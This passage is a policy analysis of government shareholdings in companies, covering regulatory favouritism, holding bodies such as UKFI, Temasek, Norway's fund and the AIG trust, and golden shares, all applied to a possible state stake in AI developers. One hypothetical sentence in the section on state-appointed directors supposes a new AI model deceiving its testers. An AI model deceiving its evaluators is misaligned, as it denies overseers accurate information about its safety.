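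The gap in fines could have causes other than favouritism. The law sometimes limits the penalties that a regulator can impose on a public body, and a regulator may reasonably prefer an order to fix the plant over a fine that local taxpayers or patients would pay. Public violators paid fines less often, but the data do not establish why. Konisky and Teodoro call for case studies of how regulators think about public and private operators.

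Konisky and Teodoro also ran the compliance test on all large air polluters, whatever their industry. Public operators again had more violations, but the gap was no longer significant. Konisky and Teodoro suggest, plausibly, that such a mixed group is hard to compare, but the result still depends on which industries are in the sample. Wallsten and Kosec (2008) had earlier studied drinking-water violations and concluded that ownership made little difference, although Konisky and Teodoro argue that the 2008 results include several ownership differences similar to the ones in their own study.

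The evidence from pollution records is also less discouraging. In the University of Kansas paper *How Does the Deterrence Effect of Regulatory Enforcement Differ*, Earnhart and Jacobson examined compliance with the Clean Water Act, which limits what operators may discharge into rivers and lakes. They tracked 728 private and 1,787 government-owned major facilities, including 1,346 municipal sewage plants, in six states each month from September 1997 to January 2016.

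Earnhart and Jacobson found that government-owned facilities committed fewer violations after a regulator took enforcement action against them, but found no significant effect on private facilities. If penalties meant little to public managers, one would expect the opposite. The researchers suggest that nonfinancial motives and institutional pressure may make public managers respond more strongly. A town's sewage manager, for example, might not care about the fine itself but might care a great deal about having to explain it to the council.

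The finding warrants some caution because an effect of the same size would have been harder to detect among private facilities, which were fewer than half as numerous. A statistically significant result for one group but not the other does not by itself prove that the groups differ.

Earnhart and Jacobson also found that regulators took enforcement action against municipal sewage plants more often than against private facilities. This is some evidence against a general habit of leniency towards public bodies, but the sewage plants also committed more discharge violations, so a fair comparison would need the number of penalties per violation. Other government facilities, such as public hospitals and power plants, got less attention from regulators than private facilities did, but they also committed fewer discharge violations, even though these kinds of facility did worse than private ones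 under the air rules.

Both studies support the claim that ownership can matter, but not that governments always go easy on public operators. Konisky did not draw Wilson and Rachal's conclusion that private management might be necessary. He said that privatisation "could be a solution" but could also reduce accountability, according to Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015). Regulators could instead offer public operators more help and stronger incentives to comply.

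### European telephone companies and utilities

The American data have a serious drawback as evidence about a government stake in an AI developer, because the same government both owned and regulated the power plant in only a small part of the sample. Of the 346 public power plants that Konisky and Teodoro counted, 302 belonged to local governments and only 15 to the federal government, while the EPA and state agencies enforced the rules.

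European telecommunications are a closer comparison. In the 1990s most European governments opened their telephone markets to competition while keeping shares in the old monopoly, known as the incumbent. They also set up the regulators that refereed between the incumbent and its new competitors. One of the regulators' most important decisions was how high to set the interconnection charge, the price a new company pays the incumbent to carry calls over its network. A higher charge moves money from the new companies to the incumbent.

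This decision closely matches the domestic-rival case in the calculation above. A high interconnection charge shifts profit to the incumbent from a rival that also pays national tax, so it adds little to tax revenue. But the government gains if it owns shares in the incumbent.

*The Effects of Public Ownership & Regulatory Independence on Regulatory Outcomes* (Edwards and Waverman, 2004) examined these charges in the European Union and found that they were higher where the state owned more of the incumbent. This suggests that governments influenced regulators in favour of their own companies. The 2006 journal version, which according to Bortolotti and colleagues covers the incumbents of 15 countries from 1997 to 2003, found a weaker effect in countries whose institutions gave the regulator more independence from the government. European law already required governments to separate regulation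 from ownership, but countries did so to very different degrees.

The study tests the right kind of decision, and its result fits the theory that a shareholding government favours its own company. But 15 companies over seven years provide at most 105 annual observations. Countries also did not choose their ownership at random. Britain, for example, set up a telecoms regulator in 1984, about a decade before most others. When privatisation and experienced regulation occur together, it is hard to tell which lowered the charges.

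Bauer (2005), in *Regulation and state ownership*, studied telecommunications between 2000 and 2004 and found only weak evidence that regulators set more favourable interconnection prices for companies with state shareholders. The effect faded as countries made regulation more independent. Bauer also found no clear evidence that governments used state-owned telephone companies more than private ones for social purposes, such as serving unprofitable areas, without openly paying for it. He concluded that independent regulators, a right of appeal and review by competition authorities appeared to protect against capture, in which a company gains control over its own regulator.

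The two papers differ mostly on how large the favouritism was. Both found that it shrank as regulators became more independent. Bauer's study period starts three years later, when newer regulators had had time to establish themselves, so the weaker effect may reflect a real improvement. It may also reflect the difficulty of measuring the effect precisely with so few companies.

But formal independence may not be enough. Bortolotti and colleagues studied 88 European energy, telecommunications, water and transport utilities listed on the stock market between 1994 and 2005. They looked at each company's market-to-book ratio, which is its stock-market value divided by the value of its assets in the accounts, rather than at regulators' decisions. The ratio should rise if investors expect a regulator to treat the company favorably.

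In the three years after a country set up an independent regulator, state-controlled telephone and energy companies had ratios about 15 percent higher than privately controlled ones. In the fuller statistical analysis, more state ownership was also associated with a higher value, but only for companies whose regulator was independent on paper. This association tended to appear in countries where parliaments, courts and rival parties did little to restrain the government.

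The history of these companies helps to explain why state ownership would become more valuable after a government hands its powers to an independent regulator. Before the reforms, European governments often ordered utilities to keep prices low and employ surplus workers, which was bad for shareholders. After the reforms, the governments had private co-owners and wanted dividends. If ministers kept some informal influence over the new regulator, they could use it to raise the company's profits, which would also benefit the private shareholders. Bortolotti and colleagues call it "reluctant regulation" when a government delegates its powers by law but continues to interfere in practice.

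Other explanations are possible. Private utilities should have benefited equally if regulators simply favoured companies in general, perhaps to encourage investment. But governments might have kept the most promising companies and sold the rest. Bortolotti and colleagues tried to rule this out with instrumental variables, a technique that uses variation in ownership and regulation that does not depend on a company's value. The technique relies on assumptions that are hard to verify. A high share price also reflects what investors expected from regulators, which may differ from what the regulators did.

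Private utilities could also influence a regulator, by taking on debt. Bortolotti and colleagues summarise an earlier paper on the same companies, in which private utilities under independent regulators carried more debt than state-controlled ones, and more debt went with higher regulated prices. A regulator that does not want a heavily indebted utility to fail may allow it to charge more. Bortolotti and colleagues suggest that state-controlled companies did not need this tactic. A government that sells its shares therefore removes one source of pressure on the regulator but may leave another in place.

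Ownership also seems to affect only some outcomes. *Regulatory Independence, Investment and Political Interference* (Cambini and Rondi, 2011) studied 80 listed utilities in the European Union from 1994 to 2004. Companies invested more when they had an independent regulator, and whether they were privately or publicly owned made no significant difference. Utilities build expensive networks that they cannot move or resell, so they hesitate to invest if a government might later force their prices down. An independent regulator makes that less likely. Investment was also higher under more conservative governments, but this difference shrank, and could reverse, where the regulator was independent. In Cambini and Rondi's interpretation, this was partly because independence restrained politicians and partly because conflict between politicians and regulators made companies nervous.

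### Applying the results to AI developers

The European finding that independence reduces favouritism is the most useful for AI because it comes from governments that partly owned the companies they regulated. Both telecoms studies support it, though *Reluctant regulation* adds the caveat that ministers may keep their influence after a law declares the regulator independent. A US government that owned shares in OpenAI or Anthropic would resemble those European governments more than it would resemble the EPA inspecting a town's power plant. The nearest American parallel is the car industry after 2009, when the federal government owned most of General Motors and also regulated the safety of cars made by GM's competitor Toyota.

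The size of the effect in these studies cannot be applied to a 5 percent stake in an AI developer that had always been private, because none of them isolates the effect of such a stake. The American studies compare public facilities with private ones, and the European studies deal mainly with former monopolies in which the state had kept large holdings. The calculation at the start suggests that a 5 percent stake gives the government little financial reason to favor the company, but political credit and access to ministers may not shrink in proportion to the stake. A president who personally negotiated a 5 percent stake might care more about the company than a minister who inherited a 60 percent stake in a telephone company.

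The decisions also differ. A competitor can compare an interconnection charge with the charge in a neighbouring country, appeal against it, and get it changed the following year. Most of the violations in the American records were modest and often repeated, so regulators had many chances to correct themselves. A decision to release a dangerous AI model could be hard to reverse, particularly if the developer publishes the model for anyone to copy. The evidence of danger may also be ambiguous, which makes a lenient decision easier to defend. On the other hand, a government has far more to lose from a catastrophe than from overpriced telephone calls. The net effect of these differences is uncertain, and data on prices and routine pollution cannot settle it.

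All of these studies also examine only how regulators applied existing rules. A government with shares in an AI developer could help the company earlier, by writing weak rules or none. The methods used in these studies would miss that help, because there would be no violation to count and no missing fine. This may be the greater danger in the United States, where federal testing of advanced models is still voluntary.

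Even with binding rules, statistics would be of limited help in detecting favouritism. Konisky and Teodoro's estimate for fines rests on 9,445 observations, whereas a regulator of the most capable AI models would deal with perhaps half a dozen companies and make a few major decisions about each per year. Anyone looking for favouritism would have to examine each decision individually, along with the test results, the regulator's reasons and its contacts with the shareholding ministry.

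## Who holds the shares: ministries, holding companies, funds and trusts

A government that acquires shares in an AI developer has to decide who will vote and eventually sell them. In the Intel deal, the US government gave that job to a ministry, the Department of Commerce. In other cases, governments have put a separate body between the ministry and the company. Britain set up a company, UK Financial Investments (UKFI), to hold its shares in the banks it rescued in 2008. Singapore and Norway use large investment funds, Temasek and the Government Pension Fund Global respectively. In 2009, the United States placed its controlling stake in the insurer American International Group (AIG) with a trust.

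| Holding body | Who appoints its managers | Who can instruct them | What they publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department (Intel) | The president, with the Senate's consent | The president | No single register of stakes; Intel disclosed the terms of its own deal |
| UKFI (RBS, Lloyds) | The Treasury chose the chair | The Treasury, through a framework document; ministers approved share sales | The framework document and an annual report |
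| Temasek (Singtel and many others) | Its board, with the consent of Singapore's president | Nobody on particular investments, by its own account | An annual review, though the law does not demand public accounts |
| Norwegian pension fund | The central bank's board, which the government appoints | The finance ministry, through a public mandate | Its holdings, and its votes five days before each meeting |
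| AIG trust | The Federal Reserve Bank of New York, after consulting the Treasury | Nobody on most votes; the New York Fed had to approve any sale | Reports to the New York Fed, with no duty to report to the public |

### Ministries

A ministry is the shareholder closest to government policy, because the minister who owns the shares also answers for that policy. The British Business Bank, which supports lending to small companies, has a cabinet minister as its only shareholder. Britain adds some distance by having a specialist company represent the ministry. HM Treasury's *Framework Document* for the National Wealth Fund, a state investor in infrastructure, names the Treasury as the shareholder and UK Government Investments (UKGI) as its representative.

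A framework document sets out which decisions belong to ministers and which to the company, but it constrains ministers only weakly. HM Treasury's *UKGI Framework Document 2024* (2024), which covers UKGI itself, "does not convey any legal powers or responsibilities", though both sides agree to operate within it. A minister who broke such an agreement would not necessarily be breaking the law.

Ministries are also becoming bigger investors. The National Audit Office's *Managing the government's financial investments* (2026) valued the British government's portfolio of financial transactions at £203 billion in March 2024. The Treasury expects such transactions to rise from 1.6 percent of departments' capital spending in 2025-26 to 5.8 percent by 2029-30. A ministry could therefore treat shares in an AI company as a fairly ordinary purchase.

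The Intel deal shows the danger of letting a ministry hold shares directly, because the same department could offer the company grants, restrict its exports and take a stake in it. The advantage is that it is clear who is responsible, and a legislature can call the minister in to explain.

### A holding company: UKFI and the British banks

Britain put £45.5 billion into Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) and owned 84 percent of it at the peak. It also owned 43 percent of Lloyds. The Treasury created UK Financial Investments (UKFI) in November 2008 to manage these shares. UKFI's framework document required it to protect the taxpayer's investment and sell it in an orderly way, while paying attention to financial stability and competition. UKFI was supposed to stay out of the banks' daily management, including individual lending and pay decisions.

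James Leigh-Pemberton, who ran UKFI from 2013, told MPs that UKFI came up with the share sales and its own efforts to influence the banks, according to a UK Parliament transcript. It then sent recommendations to ministers for approval. On his account, ministers could block UKFI's plans but did not initiate them.

Bankers' pay was an exception. Hansard's *Banking* (2011) records a Treasury minister, Lord Sassoon, telling the House of Lords that UKFI managed the RBS shares on an arm's-length and commercial basis. Two sentences later, he said the government had "made it clear to RBS" that its bonus pool should shrink.

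A year later RBS awarded its chief executive, Stephen Hester, a bonus of £963,000 (Ashton, 2012, *RBS settles chief's bonus*). Hester turned it down after a public outcry. Robin Budenberg, then UKFI's chairman, admitted to MPs that UKFI had misjudged the reaction, and The Herald reported that the Chancellor of the Exchequer, George Osborne, had been consulted beforehand. Budenberg also told the Treasury Committee that he had heard arguments for bonuses "far lower than what I considered to be commercially sustainable". According to The Herald, he said Osborne had accepted UKFI's case against such low bonuses.

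UKFI sometimes resisted, at least by its chairman's account, but it lost in 2014. European rules allowed a bank to pay bonuses worth twice an employee's salary only if shareholders agreed, and RBS could not win that vote without UKFI. Early reports said UKFI had refused, but The Herald later reported that Osborne had stepped in to block the payments. MPs accused him of using UKFI as a "fig leaf" to hide how much he controlled the bank. At the Treasury Committee's session that October (*Oral evidence*, 2014), the chair began by asking Leigh-Pemberton whether UKFI operated at arm's length at all. He replied that it did, in the sense that it determined its own day-to-day operations.

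The government bypassed UKFI to influence bank lending. In early 2009, in return for offering to insure the banks against losses on their bad loans, the Treasury obtained promises of £25 billion in extra lending from RBS and £14 billion from Lloyds over the following year. Because the Treasury contracted directly with the banks, UKFI could keep its rule against interfering in lending while its owner set lending targets. A government with shares in an AI developer could similarly bypass the body that holds them by attaching conditions to a purchasing contract or a data centre permit.

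The government also failed to keep its distance after UKFI's staff and operations moved to UKGI in March 2018, a transfer described in UKGI's *Relationship Framework Document*. In July 2023 Alison Rose, the chief executive of NatWest (formerly RBS), admitted that she had discussed the politician Nigel Farage's bank account with a journalist. The board declared its confidence in her, but she resigned within hours, after the Treasury and the prime minister's office made their concerns known. The state, which owned 39 percent of NatWest at the time, did not need to call a shareholder vote.

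UKFI was better at selling shares. The chancellor, George Osborne, decided to start selling RBS at a loss and announced the plan in June 2015. In August, UKFI sold 5.4 percent of the bank at 330 pence a share. The government had paid about 502 pence, so it lost roughly £1.1 billion. The National Audit Office, which audits public spending, reviewed the sale in 2017 and found that UKFI had managed it well and got as good a price as the circumstances allowed.

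From August 2021 the Treasury also let the investment bank Morgan Stanley decide when to sell some of the NatWest shares. Morgan Stanley sold them in small amounts under a trading plan, within limits the Treasury had set in advance. The government sold its last shares on 30 May 2025, almost 17 years after the rescue. It had recovered about £35 billion, some £10.5 billion less than it put in. UKFI's instructions required it to sell but set no deadline, and the government held shares in the bank for far longer than anyone had planned in 2008.

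### Funds: Temasek and Norway

Temasek began in 1974, when Singapore's government moved its shares in 35 companies out of the ministries. The finance minister's office is still the only shareholder. The constitution requires the president's consent to appoint or remove Temasek's directors and chief executive, which makes it harder for a cabinet to fill the board with allies. Temasek says neither the president nor the government takes part in its investment decisions.

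Temasek's largest holdings include roughly half of Singtel, Singapore's main telephone company. A ministry other than finance oversees the telecoms regulator, so Singapore formally separates the owner from the regulator, although both ministers sit in the same cabinet. Ho Ching ran Temasek from 2004 to 2021, and for nearly all of that time her husband, Lee Hsien Loong, was prime minister. Until late 2007 he was also finance minister and therefore represented Temasek's shareholder. This doesn't show that he interfered, but an outsider who wanted to check would have had little information, because Temasek published no accounts until 2004 and still decides for itself how much to disclose.

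Singtel, a Temasek company, owned 35 percent of Indonesia's largest mobile operator, and another Temasek company held a large stake in the second largest. Temasek argued that it did not direct either investment, but in 2007 Indonesia's competition authority treated them as parts of one group and ruled that Temasek had broken competition law. Indonesia's Supreme Court upheld the decision the following year. A foreign regulator may take the same view of two AI developers that share a state owner, even if the owner takes care not to direct them.

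Norway's sovereign wealth fund, worth about $2 trillion, invests the country's oil and gas revenue. The finance ministry writes the mandate, parliament debates important changes to it, and the central bank manages the money. The fund invests only outside Norway, so the Norwegian government does not regulate most of the companies in which it holds shares. On average the fund owns about 1.5 percent of the shares in the world's listed companies. The mandate prevents it from holding more than 10 percent of the voting shares in any one of them, so it does not control any.

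The fund does vote its shares. It announces its votes five days ahead and explains any vote against a company's board. In November 2025 it said it would vote against a pay package for Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, that could be worth $1 trillion. With about 1 percent of the shares, the fund could object publicly but had little power over the outcome, and the other shareholders approved the package by a wide margin.

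The fund can also sell its shares. An independent Council on Ethics recommends companies to exclude, for reasons such as human rights abuses or nuclear weapons production, and since 2015 the central bank has made the final decision instead of the ministry. In August 2025 the bank excluded the American manufacturer Caterpillar because its bulldozers were used to destroy Palestinian property. The US State Department said it was "very troubled". That November the Norwegian parliament suspended the ethical exclusions while a committee reviewed the rules. The finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, had warned that the existing rules might force the fund to sell some of the world's largest technology companies, several of which provide cloud services to the Israeli authorities.

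This episode is the most relevant to AI because the fund's largest holdings included Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon, all major AI companies. When an ethical rule threatened a large part of the fund's returns, politicians suspended it openly, by a vote in parliament, rather than by contacting the fund's managers directly. But the managers' independence did not help once parliament had changed the rules they worked under.

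### A diversified fund and an AI-only fund

Some American proposals would create a fund very different from Norway's. Such a fund might own half of every AI developer and nothing else, much like the one in the Sanders bill, and the law might forbid it to sell its shares.

A fund that held shares in competing domestic developers would at least avoid the bias towards a single company that a stake in OpenAI alone would create. If a regulator delayed one developer's model and the customers went to another developer in the fund, the fund would lose on one holding and gain about as much on the other.

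Problems arise when a rule affects the whole industry. Suppose a safety rule lowers the combined value of AI developers by $100 billion but spares other listed companies an expected $150 billion in losses from cyberattacks and accidents. The AI-only fund owns half of the developers' shares, so it loses $50 billion. A fund that owns 1.5 percent of every listed company loses $1.5 billion on the developers and gains $2.25 billion on the rest, for a net gain of $750 million. In this invented example, the AI-only fund would want the government to drop the rule and the diversified fund would want to keep it, so diversification can reverse an owner's interest as well as shrink it.

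This argument has limits. A diversified fund has no financial reason to prevent harm to people that doesn't show up in the accounts of a listed company. And a fund that tracks the stock market will have much of its money in AI companies when they make up much of the market, as happened with Norway's fund.

The ban on selling gives the fund less reason to worry about today's share price, which is useful if a regulator has just delayed a launch, but the fund still depends on dividends. It also can't respond to a reckless developer by selling its shares, as Norway did with Caterpillar, so it has to use its votes to oppose the behavior or put up with it. With half the votes, it can't really stay neutral, because abstaining would hand the decision to the other shareholders.

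A fund could begin with AI shares and diversify gradually. If it sold a tenth of its remaining AI shares each year and invested the proceeds in a broad mix of other companies, it would hold about 35 percent of the original shares after ten years. Its interest in lenient AI rules would shrink at a similar pace. But if AI companies kept growing faster than others, citizens would miss much of the gain, and sharing that gain is the main reason people propose these funds.

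### A trust: the three trustees of AIG

In September 2008 the New York Fed, a regional bank of the US central bank, lent AIG $85 billion to keep it out of bankruptcy. AIG in turn agreed to issue shares carrying 79.9 percent of the votes, later reduced to 77.9 percent. The price was $500,000 plus the commitment to lend.

The New York Fed did not want to vote these shares because its officials had confidential information about AIG's customers and competitors. According to a Yale case study, the New Bagehot Project's *The Rescue of American International Group Module F*, there was also a legal obstacle, since neither the New York Fed nor the Treasury had the authority to own a controlling stake at that point. The New York Fed disputed this in a later lawsuit, arguing in its *FRBNY Amicus Brief in Federal Circuit* (2015) that it could legally take shares as part of the price of a loan and that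 it had chosen a trust to avoid conflicts of interest.

The New York Fed's *AIG Credit Facility Trust Agreement* (2009) appointed three trustees on $100,000 a year each: Jill Considine, Chester Feldberg and Douglas Foshee. Considine had sat on the New York Fed's board, Feldberg had worked there for 36 years, and Foshee chaired the board of a branch of the Dallas Fed. Their job was to vote the shares and plan a sale that would raise the most money. They could not become directors of AIG or run its daily business. They also could not elect anyone to AIG's board who had been a director or senior employee of the New York Fed or the Treasury Department within the past year.

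The trustees had no fixed terms, but the New York Fed could remove them only on grounds such as dishonesty or neglect of duty. They had "absolute discretion" over the shares, subject to substantial exceptions in the agreement. It committed their votes in advance on four sets of changes to AIG's share structure and charter, including an increase in authorised common shares from 5 billion to 19 billion. They needed the New York Fed's approval to sell the shares. If they found the agreement ambiguous, they could wait to act until the New York Fed gave written instructions, which they then had to follow.

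#### Whom the trustees served

The AIG trust existed "for the sole benefit of the Treasury". Verret (2009), a law professor, told Congress in *Flaws in the AIG Trust Agreement* that this defeated the purpose of a trust, which was to be a buffer between the company and the short-term interests of an administration. He argued that the trustees had to serve the Treasury Department instead of the taxpayer. He also objected that the agreement protected them from liability more generously than any he had seen for people managing other people's money, and that it let them take investment opportunities for themselves without offering them to AIG first.

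The first objection is weaker than it sounds, because the agreement distinguishes the "Treasury" from the "Treasury Department" and provides that money due to the Treasury goes into the government's general fund. The trustees therefore owed their loyalty to the public purse rather than to the Treasury secretary. Their own testimony, *Statement of the Trustees of the AIG Credit Facility Trust* (Considine, Feldberg and Foshee, 2009), described their task as getting the best possible outcome for taxpayers. A year later Jim Millstein, the Treasury official in charge of restructuring AIG, also called them fiduciaries for taxpayers in *Millstein Testimony before Congressional Oversight Panel* (Millstein, 2010).

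For an AI developer, though, putting taxpayers' financial return first would itself be a problem. Trustees who must get the most money for the shares have a duty to consider safety only as far as it affects the share price. Verret wanted a stricter duty to maximise value for taxpayers, which would make trustees more independent of the minister but more concerned with the company's profits.

#### How independent they were

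The trustees used their votes, and by 2010 they had nominated 11 of AIG's 13 directors, according to the New Bagehot Project. The best evidence of their independence is that they rejected every candidate the Treasury Department proposed on a separate list. The New York Fed said this in a court brief defending the trust, but the brief cites sworn testimony from two of the trustees.

The trustees were weaker on information. Considine and colleagues said they relied at first on material from the New York Fed's staff and other advisers, instead of hiring their own analysts, to save money. The New York Fed had about 15 officials stationed at AIG, and its representatives attended board meetings, which the trustees did not. As a result, the New York Fed, the lender that had given up the votes, knew more about AIG than the trustees who cast them. Trustees of an AI developer would have the same difficulty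 with safety tests unless they could pay for their own experts and see the raw results.

One federal judge decided in 2012 that the New York Fed did not control AIG, citing the trustees' discretion, but another concluded in 2015 that the trust was not truly independent. An appeals court threw out the 2015 decision two years later because the shareholders who had sued lacked standing, according to Justia's *Starr International Co. v. United States* (2017), so it did not settle the disagreement.

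The trust ended in January 2011, when AIG repaid the loan and the trustees transferred 563 million common shares to the Treasury. The trustees apparently never carried out their plan to sell the shares. The Treasury, which then owned 92 percent of AIG, had sold its entire stake by December 2012. A ministry therefore made the most important decisions about the stake, which were when to sell and at what price.

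### What creates distance, and what it costs

Protection from dismissal seems to help trustees resist the government. The AIG trustees could turn down the Treasury's candidates without risking their positions, and a fixed term would have made them more secure. But one refusal by three people who were close to retirement or had other careers is weak evidence. UKFI's chairman also resisted ministers at times without such protection.

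Public instructions don't stop a government from interfering, but they show who is responsible. In February 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, Norway's government announced that the pension fund would freeze its Russian investments and then sell them. This order was as direct as any that RBS received, and it was clear who had given it. Responsibility was less clear to MPs in the case of UKFI. In a UK Parliament transcript, a committee chair asked Budenberg "who is really running this policy?" while questioning him about an allowance for the Northern Rock Foundation, a charity linked to another rescued bank.

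A duty to sell limits how long the conflict lasts only if it has a deadline. Verret (2010) discussed a bill that would have moved the US government's crisis investments into trusts with independent trustees, to shield them from political pressure. The bill, which Congress never passed, required the trustees to sell by the end of 2011 unless they reported that waiting would earn more. But a deadline can add to the pressure on a regulator, because the government wants a high price in the months before a large sale, and recalling an AI model then would cost the government money. Selling in small amounts over several years, as Morgan Stanley did with NatWest shares, reduces that pressure.

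Of these features, only diversification changes what the owner wants. The others make it harder for a minister to act on the state's financial interest, or easier for the public to notice when one does.

All of these arrangements give voters less say, because a rule that stops ministers from intervening to win favourable headlines also stops them from intervening in response to reasonable complaints. The British public had paid for RBS and was angry about its bonuses. When Osborne blocked them, he broke the arm's-length principle to do what many voters wanted. People may feel at least as strongly about what a publicly owned AI developer sells to the army, or about how many jobs its products replace.

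The British Post Office shows the danger of arm's-length ownership. The state owned the company, whose Horizon accounting software reported shortfalls that did not exist. In 2010 Alan Bates, who led a group of sub-postmasters blamed for missing money, asked to meet the responsible minister, Ed Davey. Davey at first refused, saying that the government had an arm's-length relationship with the company and left operational matters to it. Courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters in cases that relied on Horizon data, and Parliament quashed most of those convictions by law in 2024. The government could have asked for the software's error records without meddling in the business. A body that holds AI shares at arm's length needs an exception that allows such requests, so that its managers cannot use their distance from the company as a reason to ignore evidence that the company's product is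 harming people.

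## What the state's votes, directors and golden shares can do

Whoever holds the state's shares in an AI developer can use only the rights that come with them. Shareholders elect directors and approve mergers, new shares and changes to the charter. A majority owner can usually choose the whole board, while a smaller owner's influence depends on how many others vote. If the holders of only half the shares vote, a government with 20 percent of the shares casts two-fifths of the votes, enough to defeat any proposal that needs a two-thirds majority.

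France used ordinary votes in this way at the carmaker Renault in April 2015. According to R Street, an American think tank that favours free markets, the economy minister spent about $1.3 billion to raise the state's stake temporarily from 15 to almost 20 percent. The state then blocked a proposal, backed by Renault's board, to keep one vote per share, and so gained double votes under a law that rewards long-term shareholders. R Street calls this a golden share, but France used ordinary shares. A government with 5 percent of OpenAI could also buy more, unless its agreement with the company set a limit.

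A director has one vote among perhaps ten, but sees the board's papers and can question managers before they act. The US government has no board seat at Intel. The Sanders bill could give a public fund half the seats at every large AI company. A veto lets the state stop a decision without persuading anyone. A veto can't directly make the company do something, although the state can ask for something else in return for its consent. Information rights come from contracts and don't require votes. The AIG trustees' reliance on the New York Fed for information suggests that these rights may be more useful than votes in a dispute about safety.

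### Whom a state's director serves

Directors generally owe loyalty to the company, no matter who appointed them. Britain's Companies Act 2006 requires directors to exercise independent judgment and to promote the company's success for the benefit of its shareholders as a whole. In a 1991 case, the Privy Council in London held that two directors nominated by their employer, a bank, had to ignore the bank's wishes when acting as directors. A director who harms the company therefore cannot use a minister's instruction as a defence.

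Ministers tend to expect something other than loyalty to the company from the directors they appoint, and can replace them. If a government director learns that a new model has deceived its testers, they can argue for a delay, since a disaster would hurt the company too. But if the rest of the board votes to go ahead, the duty of confidentiality normally bars the director from telling the minister, unless the law or the company permits it. If the minister wants the model launched before an election and the director thinks it is unsafe, the director should vote against the launch, even though the minister may replace them for it.

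German law loosens the secrecy rule for supervisory board members who represent a public body. They may report to that body, and the officials who receive the report must keep it confidential. This helps the state as owner, but a ministry that regulates the company's rivals or buys from them may also receive the company's secrets.

### Anglo-Persian Oil and the Treasury's promise

In 1914 the British government bought control of the Anglo-Persian Oil Company, now BP, to secure fuel for the navy, which was changing from coal to oil. The government agreed to take £2 million of ordinary shares, plus small amounts of preference shares and debt, according to The Spectator (1914). Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Anglo-Persian Oil Company* puts the resulting stake at 53 percent.

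The Treasury appointed two directors, one of them to represent the Admiralty, the ministry that ran the navy. Either could veto any resolution of the board or its committees. The other directors could appeal a veto only to the Treasury and the Admiralty.

This was an alarming power for the private shareholders, so the Treasury sent the company a letter on 20 May 1914, which Hansard (1929) prints in full. The government would use the veto only on "matters of general policy, such as":

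- activities that affected foreign, naval or military policy;
- a sale of the business or a change in its status;
- new drilling and the location of wells;
- oil sales to foreigners, or unusually large commitments to other buyers that might endanger supplies to the Admiralty.

The words "such as" made these subjects examples rather than a complete list. The last subject let the state use its power as an owner to protect its own purchase contract. The Treasury also wrote that it was "not prepared to enter into any binding agreement" about the veto. The government published the gist of the assurance in 1914 but did not publish the letter for 15 years. It also kept secret the price the Admiralty paid for its oil.

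The government kept the promise, at least formally, in that it appears never to have used the veto. In 1929, when petrol prices were rising, some people wanted the government to force the company to cut them. The prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, cited the letter and declined. This was an easy test of the promise, because officials had already found that the prices were in line with the world market.

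During the oil embargo of 1973, when the state still owned nearly half of BP, the prime minister, Edward Heath, pressed BP's chairman, Eric Drake, to supply Britain ahead of other countries. Drake asked for the order in writing, Heath did not give one, and BP spread the shortage among its customers. The earlier letter allowed the government to intervene on general policy, which surely included a wartime-style fuel shortage, so it would not have stopped Heath. He seems to have wanted BP to favour Britain without having to take responsibility for ordering it.

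Informal influence is harder to rule out. The Chancellor told Parliament that the government's directors consulted the Admiralty or the Treasury "when they require instructions" (Hansard, 1922). If the company dropped a proposal after such a consultation, the directors would have had no need to veto it.

### Golden shares in European courts

When British governments sold state companies in the 1980s, they often kept a single special share with a face value of £1. Most of these shares guarded against takeovers, typically by stopping any investor from holding more than 15 percent. But governments did not always use them. In 1989 the government gave up its share in the carmaker Jaguar more than a year before it was due to expire, and Ford bought the company.

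The European Court of Justice, the European Union's highest court, struck down several golden shares because they could deter investors from other member states. In 2003 it ruled against Britain's golden share in BAA, the owner of Heathrow airport. The share capped each investor at 15 percent of the votes and required the government's consent to sell certain airports. The court rejected Britain's argument that these were private company rules that investors had accepted when they bought shares, because the restrictions did not arise from the normal operation of company law.

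Two judgments that the European Court of Justice gave in June 2002 are useful to anyone drafting a veto over an AI developer. France's golden share in the oil company Elf-Aquitaine required investors to get a minister's approval before their holdings passed certain thresholds, but set no criteria for the minister's decision. The court rejected it because investors could not tell when approval would be refused. The court upheld Belgium's golden shares in two gas companies because the minister could object only to decisions about strategic assets such as pipelines, had to do so within 21 days, and had to give reasons that a court could review. These cases concern the free movement of capital and have no force in the United States, but they show what makes a veto predictable enough for a company to plan around.

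In 2007 the European Court of Justice ruled against the law that gave the German state of Lower Saxony its special position at Volkswagen. The law limited every shareholder to 20 percent of the votes, let a holder of 20 percent block major decisions, and reserved board seats for the federal government and Lower Saxony. Germany repealed the voting limit and the reserved seats but kept the 20 percent blocking rule, which the court let stand in 2013.

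### The US Steel share

The United States government acquired its first golden share in June 2025, as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy US Steel. The share pays no dividend, so it gives the government no direct financial reason to favour the company. It lets the government appoint one director and veto certain decisions. Associated Press' *US Steel takeover gives Trump special powers that future presidents won’t have* (2025) and S&P Global (2025) describe these rights based on company filings.

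| Decision that needs the government's consent | Scope |
|---|---|
| Cutting investment | Nippon Steel promised about $11 billion by 2028 |
| Closing, idling or selling plants | Granite City until June 2027, other plants until June 2035; temporary idling excepted |
| Moving production or jobs | Moves out of the United States |
| Changing the company's name or headquarters | Any change |
| Buying competitors | Businesses in the United States |
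| Sourcing, trade and labour | Certain decisions, including material changes in where the company gets its raw materials |

The list of decisions that the golden share covers is public, but the full national security agreement is not. While Donald Trump is president, the charter requires "the written consent of Donald J. Trump or President Trump's Designee" for these decisions. Under any other president, the power passes to the Treasury and Commerce departments. The White House told the Associated Press that the share belongs to whoever is president, which is hard to reconcile with the charter's wording.

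In *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*, Trump (2025) chose two Commerce Department officials. William Kimmitt, the under secretary for international trade, exercises the vetoes, and David Shapiro, a department lawyer, sits on the board. Kimmitt's part of the department also investigates complaints about unfairly cheap imports, which US Steel often files. The deal calls Shapiro an independent director. He is independent of Nippon Steel but not of the president, because he keeps his seat only while he works for the government, unless Trump decides otherwise. US Steel is also a Delaware company, and Delaware courts have held that the directors of a wholly owned subsidiary should run it for the benefit of the parent. If that rule applies despite the golden share, Shapiro's duty as a director is to serve Nippon Steel's interests.

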